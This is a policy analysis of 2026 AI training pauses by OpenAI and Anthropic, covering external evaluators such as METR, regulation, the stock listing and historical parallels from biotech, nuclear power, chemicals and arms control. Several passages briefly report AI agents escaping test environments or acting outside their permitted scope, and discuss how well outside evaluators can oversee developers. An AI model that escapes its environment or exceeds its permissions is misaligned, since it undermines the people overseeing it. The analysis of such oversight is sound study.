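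Coxon's resignation probably cost him a lot, since NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. That makes it more likely that he believed his own warning. The warning came only days before Amodei's essay, but Amodei did not give it as a reason, and the essay's detailed proposal probably took longer than that to prepare.

Embedded evaluators are the clearest sign of expert influence. Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year, and METR had piloted deeper access with four companies in February. In September Amodei proposed permanent access and named METR as a suitable evaluator. Seventeen days later, the six signatories of the White House accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The idea predated the break-in, and evaluators examine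 much more than the fault behind it. This fits Kingdon's account, in which specialists prepare proposals before a policy window opens.

Companies adopted less of another expert proposal. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate pauses when models fail. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused separately, each after its own security failures, and they had no joint test for when to pause.

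### Laws, lawsuits and the White House accord

Companies that expect strict laws have reason to show restraint beforehand. By the end of November, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, calls for new restrictions were building and the balance of power in Washington would soon shift. This pressure may help explain why Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published policy proposals on the same day.

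It explains the earlier steps less well. On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, publicised his request for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. OpenAI had already paused its most capable training runs. Amodei had been asking for strict laws since before the break-in. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (ypyl, 2026) reports that by June he had proposed compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

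Amodei's November proposals also count against the idea that he mainly wanted to avoid regulation. A company trying to avoid regulation would offer its voluntary steps as a substitute for law, but Amodei asked for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a much more capable model to improve the next one, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. He wanted authorities to be able to stop training and internal use as well as public release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law.

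OpenAI's response to Florida is more ambiguous. It was willing to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It may have wanted fair rules, or it may have hoped to replace an order against itself with a slower negotiation over rules for the whole industry. A common rule required by law would also let both companies adopt restrictions without the antitrust risk of agreeing to them privately.

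The Florida case shows how earlier pledges can create pressure. Uthmeier challenged Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. The state's lawyers argued that OpenAI had conceded that its service posed an existential risk and had asked the government to restrain it. Whatever Altman's motives in July, his remarks had made it more awkward to carry on as before. The "spiral model" of Risse, Ropp and Sikkink describes the same kind of pressure on governments.

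The White House accord probably spread the evaluator idea to companies that would not otherwise have adopted it so soon. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed alongside companies that had already made similar promises. Frontier safety policies spread to more companies in the same way after the Seoul summit. But companies might also prefer a voluntary accord to a law, and signing one does not show how much access an evaluator will get.

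### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic filed a draft for its share offering in early June, according to The Decoder, and raised $81 billion in November, the largest initial public offering on record. So it took nearly all its steps on pacing while preparing to sell shares or just after. A reputation for responsibility might attract investors, and warnings about extremely powerful AI also advertise how powerful a company's products are.

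The order of announcements only partly fits this explanation. If Anthropic wanted to impress investors with its caution, it should have announced its largest sacrifice, the delay, before the offering. It made its pledge about evaluators in September and admitted METR in October, but did not announce the delay until 11 days after trading began. Anthropic could have waited to avoid frightening investors with news of a late product, but that would explain only the timing of the announcement, not the delay itself. A listed company also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors, so a public claim about the training schedule carried more legal risk in late November than it would have in early summer.

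The shares rose 15.9 per cent, to $106.45, on the day of the essay. In the previous week they had dipped below their offer price of $83, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei had no reliable way to predict the rise, so it is weak evidence that the delay was a publicity exercise.

It is also unclear what investors liked. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible to improve security, and that Claude had made this faster. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day as the remark attracted attention. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because they expected Claude to take business from software companies, in which case the rise is weak evidence of how they value safety.

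The listing can't explain OpenAI's pauses, both of which followed escapes by its own agents. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company gave no figures and has an interest in appearing to have made a sacrifice, but a pause in training its best models would plainly set it back in a close race.

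### Why the 2023 letter had so little effect

The Future of Life Institute's letter is a point of comparison because it made similar arguments when models were weaker. It was well publicized and eventually drew many more signatures than the staff letter.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Develop tools to pace automated AI research |
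| Main signatories | The public, academics and some technology leaders | Employees and executives of frontier developers |
| What models could do | Hold conversations and write text and code, with little ability to act alone | Work as agents and contribute to AI research |
| Comparable incident | None | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Response | Most companies carried on | Two companies paused some training, and one of them later delayed its next model |

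Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He writes that studying how the models of that time might go wrong would have been like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes another year or two would now greatly reduce the risk, because current models reveal so much about how training can succeed or fail.

His argument is reasonable for alignment research but less convincing for everything else. Companies could have used six months in 2023 to improve security, and governments could have used the time to recruit inspectors and draft laws. That work doesn't require a model capable of deceiving anyone, and it might have given METR more staff and better access by 2026.

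The comparison counts against the idea that a capability shock and a campaign are enough together. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised the public and many researchers only months before the 2023 letter. In 2026 there was also an actual break-in, and AI systems were visibly speeding up research. Either could have been decisive, but one pair of cases isn't enough to separate their effects, especially since the signatories changed too. It is harder for an executive to dismiss an appeal as ignorant when it comes from the people who build the models.

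The milder wording cannot fully explain the different response, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training even though the letter hadn't asked any company to.

Amodei still rejected the 2023 proposal. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build it first, that its benefits are large, and that it can be built safely. He did accept a slower pace of development. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. His answer would show whether competition is his main objection or he would object even without it.

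### Companies that kept going

OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the other developers in two ways whose effects are hard to separate. Both have employed many people who worry about AI risk, and both had disclosed that their models had acted outside their permitted scope. If either factor is enough on its own, it should also have led to a pause or pacing pledge at a company that lacks the other.

Google comes closest to being such a company. It employs many safety researchers, some of whom signed the letter. Hassabis called for an international standards body before the letter appeared and endorsed Amodei's essay in September. Google also took part in METR's pilot and signed the White House accord. Yet if Freedom Bunker's account is right, Google released new frontier models about once every ten days from mid-October to mid-November. Concerned experts and a sympathetic executive apparently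 weren't enough to slow its releases when the company had no public crisis of its own.

However, releases are an imperfect measure of caution. Google might have tested each model for longer than it used to, or finished training the models before September. A company can also keep selling new versions while it slows the research behind later ones, just as Anthropic kept selling its existing models during its delay.

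Meta showed some of the same signs of interest. Three of its senior researchers signed the letter, and the company joined both the pilot and the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, but he also said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Meta may therefore accept that a developer should hold back an unsafe model while rejecting a slowdown for all developers. The first norm is much older, and a company that believes its models are safe has to do less to follow it.

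Rivals' restraint may also have made Anthropic's delay easier. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi argued that Anthropic's lead at the high end now allowed it to hold back too, without any formal agreement. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay a highly capable model when it clearly leads. But Google's releases would have reduced any lead by late November, and Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's research really had doubled in speed, six weeks of delay would also lose about as much progress as twelve weeks would have a year before.

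### Self-policing and regulatory capture

Many critics doubted that companies should supervise their own restraint. Amodei partly agrees, and wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He and the critics disagree about whether the voluntary steps are worth much without a law.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence standards that apply to accountants. He wrote this in September, before Anthropic had announced its terms.

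The terms address some of his objections. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them.

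The negotiations had been difficult. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic then became more open. The companies also choose their own evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity group with Anthropic's lowest level of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

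METR's November assessment gives some support to both sides. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, saying it might help other developers move faster, and thezvi concluded that companies had not delivered the full employee-like access they had promised. But METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, and it did so, along with its main conclusions about risk. This suggests that METR had at least some independence.

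The delay itself is harder to check. Anthropic continued small-scale internal research, and outsiders don't know how ready the new model was in November, so pretraining might have started late anyway. The staff transfers make this less likely, because a company that only wanted to appear to delay would have had little reason to take people off the work it claimed to be postponing. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others.

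OpenAI's promises are vaguer. It proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, to be relaxed as safeguards improve, and said that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His reading is hard to refute until OpenAI states a numerical limit and what would justify raising it. OpenAI did decide to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, even though the figures are commercially sensitive, so outsiders will be able to see some of its progress.

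Critics on the opposite side warn of regulatory capture, a charge David Sacks made in September. In November Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that regulating frontier developers would let established companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had thought a lot about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

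Anthropic's delay partly meets Sacks's challenge to the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Some of Amodei's proposals also don't resemble a typical attempt at regulatory capture. A company that wanted to control the rules would usually favor protection from lawsuits and a single federal law that overrode the states, since it would then have to influence only one legislature. Amodei argued against both, and he wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small firms.

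A company approaching the frontier has more reason to worry, because it would have to pay for audits and resident evaluators and go through long waits while its established rivals already had strong models and experience with METR. Amodei may sincerely want the rules and still profit from them. Legislators could reduce the established companies' advantage by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators, so that a newcomer would not have to build its own relationship with them.

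thezvi has a different worry, that companies would obey the rules without revealing much. He cites the separate document that Anthropic wrote for the Californian law. Companies could treat compulsory risk assessments in the same way, and less conscientious ones would find it easiest.

### What companies had done by the start of December

| Promise or proposal | Position at the start of December 2026 |
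|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Working since October, with one assessment published |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised in September, with control over publication in dispute by October |
| OpenAI's training pause | Began in September, with its end date unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, though OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | Under way until at least January 2027 |
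| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced as a trial |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers | Proposed for legislation |
| Common limits on capability | Proposed, without agreed figures |
| A standards body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned for early 2027 |

Companies had carried out only steps they could take alone, and they had reversed some of these quickly. OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks, and the company restarted its largest planned training run before the end of that month. Measures that would bind several companies were still proposals, even though executives at four companies had agreed in September that the industry should slow down.

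Anthropic's 14-day wait may not slow its work much, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they study the new one. The delay in pretraining is a better test of its commitment to slowing down. Amodei has promised to extend that delay if security and alignment have not improved enough by January, when competitors will have had several more weeks to catch up. METR's evaluators should be able to see whether Anthropic meets its own standard before it starts pretraining, though what the public learns will depend partly on the redactions.

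## Did shocks or experts change safety practice in other dangerous fields?

The AI pauses of 2026 followed a break-in, faster AI research and a staff campaign, all within a few months, so the effects of each are hard to separate. The causes are easier to separate in some other fields. Molecular biologists held back some experiments in 1974 although nobody had been hurt. American nuclear operators and chemical companies both promised to police themselves after disasters, but the nuclear operators also faced a regulator that could shut their plants. Experts had worked out many of the ideas behind nuclear arms control before the Cuban missile crisis frightened political leaders.

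### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the class, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. Nobody had yet cloned a gene this way, so Pollack's argument seems to have been enough to stop the work without a capability shock.

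While Berg held back, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) cloned bacterial genes in March 1973, avoiding tumour viruses. Yi thinks the suspension in Berg's laboratory inadvertently gave them the opportunity. Later that year they worked with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, to get bacteria to copy frog DNA. Yi calls this experiment a catalyst for the moratorium that followed, because it suggested that bacteria could carry almost any gene, including dangerous ones.

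The moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which many writers have praised as an act of foresight, followed a capability shock, though there had been no accident. One laboratory stopped in 1971 out of foresight alone, but the wider field acted only after the cloning experiments had succeeded.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and seven colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested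 but everyone complied. The library is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which later ran the safety rules, so it has some interest in reporting that the pause worked. The claim is still plausible because the letter covered a narrow set of experiments for a limited time.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out discussion of genetically engineering people and of military uses, which probably made agreement easier. The participants decided that most work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) requires little more for low-risk experiments than safety cabinets, restricted access and a ban on sucking liquids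 into pipettes by mouth. For high-risk experiments, it requires airlocks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. Scientists were to keep deferring a few experiments, such as cloning DNA that contains toxin genes.

The NIH issued guidelines based on these principles in July 1976. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding. It began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978, partly because new findings suggested that bacteria couldn't easily express natural genes from higher organisms. Because the change followed evidence about the danger, it looks more like learning than the gradual drift Vaughan described at NASA.

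Commercial pressure was growing at the same time. Stanford applied for a patent on the cloning technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. In 1977, UCSF researchers racing to clone the insulin gene discovered that they had broken the NIH guidelines. They kept working with their clones but eventually destroyed them. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded, used artificial genes partly because the guidelines didn't restrict them in the same way.

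The NIH guidelines didn't bind private companies that took no federal money. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) shows that local governments filled part of this gap. In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium, then wrote rules stricter than the federal ones. In 1982, while the biotechnology company Biogen was negotiating with Cambridge over a larger plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, and its president ended up taking samples from the sewers. Companies still came to see local rules as useful because they made the public's reaction more predictable, and ninety communities around Boston had adopted such rules by 2024. City councils therefore did much to sustain the process that scientists had started.

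### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that assesses plants and spreads good practice. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine, so the industry could draw on the navy's experience.

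INPO relies heavily on embarrassment. Once a year, it shows the operators' chief executives a performance ranking in a closed session, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the executives' sense that they depended on one another, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

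Peer pressure worked alongside favorable industry conditions and the threat of federal action. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Rees thought it helped that there were few companies and that government regulation reduced competition between them. Rees also described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the Commission its own assessment of an operator, and in one of these cases the Commission ordered a shutdown. Executives at the bottom of the ranking therefore risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment in front of their peers.

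The accident was very probably necessary for INPO's creation, since the industry founded it within months. INPO's own effect on safety is harder to judge because the government also tightened its rules after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to the protest movements against nuclear plants, whose members learned enough engineering and law to identify each plant's faults. The article also argues that safety culture declined after a Republican Congress targeted regulation in the 1990s. The Nation is a left-wing magazine with a clear position on this, but its account does show that there were advocates before the accident. INPO has lasted, and it was still publishing guidance on safety culture in 2013.

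### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation in the United States was already falling, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it dropped from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. People who didn't live near a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so in this industry too, one company's accident could damage the reputation of the others.

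The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989, following a Canadian programme from the mid-1980s. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

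King and Lenox tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Federal law required the facilities to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers did not have to rely on the association's figures.

They first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, using the amount whose accidental release triggers emergency reporting:

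emissions score = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reporting limit in pounds)

The limit is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a factory that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. King and Lenox then estimated the expected score for a facility of the same size and branch of the industry in the same year. They standardized the gap between the actual and expected scores to show whether a facility was unusually dirty. A company improves if its average gap shrinks from one year to the next.

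| Comparison of companies, 1990–1996 | Members' yearly improvement relative to non-members | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for size, visibility, earlier emissions and type of business | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Also allowing for permanent differences between companies | −0.070 | 0.040 |

In the first estimate, members improved more slowly than comparable non-members, by about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The second estimate depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is much less precise, and its result could be due to chance. King and Lenox therefore found no sign that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

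A separate analysis included the years before Responsible Care. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with only about 2 for members. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so someone looking only at members might have credited Responsible Care for the drop in their pollution.

Companies with high emissions for their branch of the industry were more likely to belong, which suggests that some used membership as cover, as sociologists would expect from decoupling. But members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme could also have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it, in which case the comparison understates its benefits. Lenox attributed the industry's long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient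 production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verify. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If the report is right, experts influenced the industry by measuring its performance, years after the disaster had led to a weak code.

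### Nuclear arms control

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the idea and practice of nuclear arms control. There had never been a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations of one came from experts' theories and models. In Adler's account, the community's ideas spread from the United States to the Soviet Union and shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles.

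The treaty's content is good evidence for expert influence. It limited missile defences, and a frightened leader is unlikely to arrive at that idea without help, because most people would think that a country is safer if it can shoot down incoming missiles. Arms control theorists argued that a rival would respond to defences by building more missiles, and that either side might be tempted to strike first if it thought its defences could stop the retaliation.

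The rival explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Test ban negotiations had begun in 1958, so the timing suggests that the crisis helped break the deadlock. The link also addressed a specific problem from the crisis, when messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive.

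The crisis can't have inspired either measure, because experts had already discussed both. It probably explains why the governments acted in 1963, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. It explains the 1972 treaty less well, because a decade had passed and the treaty addressed a different problem.

Realists can offer a third explanation, that by 1972 the two superpowers had roughly equal forces and both wanted to avoid paying for expensive defences. This may explain why they were willing to make a deal. Adler replies, in a passage quoted in a reader's notes on his article, *Adler emergence of cooperation* (2008), that the influence of experts explains why the superpowers thought of cooperation as arms control in the first place.

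Not all of these agreements lasted. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines American and Russian nuclear cooperation programmes from the 1990s that a network of scientists and strategists had supported. Many eventually faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. Experts can apparently give governments a shared plan, but not always a lasting reason to follow it.

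### The four cases compared

| Case | Shock | Prepared proposal | Sanction | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A jump in capability, but no accident | Partly: existing precautions for dangerous microbes | Loss of NIH funding, and later local law | Yes, though the NIH relaxed its rules as the apparent danger fell |
| Nuclear power | Accident | Partly: the navy's practices | The federal regulator could close a plant | Yes, though INPO's own effect is hard to isolate |
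| Chemicals | Accident | Yes, by 1989: the Canadian programme | None in the period studied | The programme lasted, but members improved no faster than non-members |
| Arms control | Near miss | Yes | Only the other side's response | Mixed: some agreements lasted and others ended |

These cases suggest that a shock and a prepared proposal are often enough to get a new rule adopted, but that people are more likely to follow it if an outsider can punish them for breaking it. Bhopal killed far more people than Three Mile Island, yet the chemical industry's code had less apparent effect on its members than the nuclear industry's rules had on theirs, so the size of the disaster can't explain the difference. The recombinant DNA case shows that a field can act before an accident, though perhaps not before a surprising experiment.

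Four selected cases can't prove this. Shock, proposal and sanction can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations, and these cases cover only a few. In none of them did experts have a proposal without any shock, the combination that would best test persuasion. Such cases are hard to find because historians seldom write about warnings that nobody heeded.

The entries in the table also depend on judgement. For example, someone who doesn't count the frog experiment as a shock would conclude that experts alone were enough in 1974. Fields with sanctions also had other advantages. Nuclear operators were few and competed little, so they might have followed INPO even without a powerful regulator. University laboratories, power companies, chemical manufacturers and governments differ in so many ways that a factor outside the table could explain the results.

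### How AI developers differ

AI changes much faster than these fields did. The NIH issued its guidelines 17 months after Asilomar, when most of the experiments they covered were still recognisable. A reactor changes so little from year to year that INPO can compare its performance over time. But a committee that took 17 months to write rules for a particular AI model would probably finish after the developer had replaced the model.

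AI developers are also private companies competing with each other. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) compares Amodei's proposal with Asilomar and argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but "commercial rivals rarely hold back". The later history of recombinant DNA supports this, since compliance became less reliable once researchers were racing to make insulin. Most American biologists also depended on one public funder, whereas no single investor or agency has that power over every AI developer.

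The chemical industry is probably the closest parallel, because its companies were competitors that shared a reputation. When Amodei asked every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, he appealed to the same sense of mutual dependence that Rees found among nuclear executives. Chemical companies also depended on one another's conduct, but that did not make Responsible Care's members improve faster. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, like Responsible Care. California's power to fine developers that break their safety frameworks is closer to the nuclear model, except that each developer writes its own framework.

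AI also has no settled measure of harm. King and Lenox could detect a weak programme because factories had to report their emissions and the government had already ranked the chemicals by danger. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. An AI developer can count the dangerous requests it blocks or the times its agents escape a test environment, but these counts depend on how hard it looks and what it chooses to disclose. They are also weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

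King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies and impose sanctions. The METR evaluators at Anthropic are informed, but they can't impose sanctions. They can check whether the company follows its procedures, but there is no agreed way to tell how much safer those procedures make its models.
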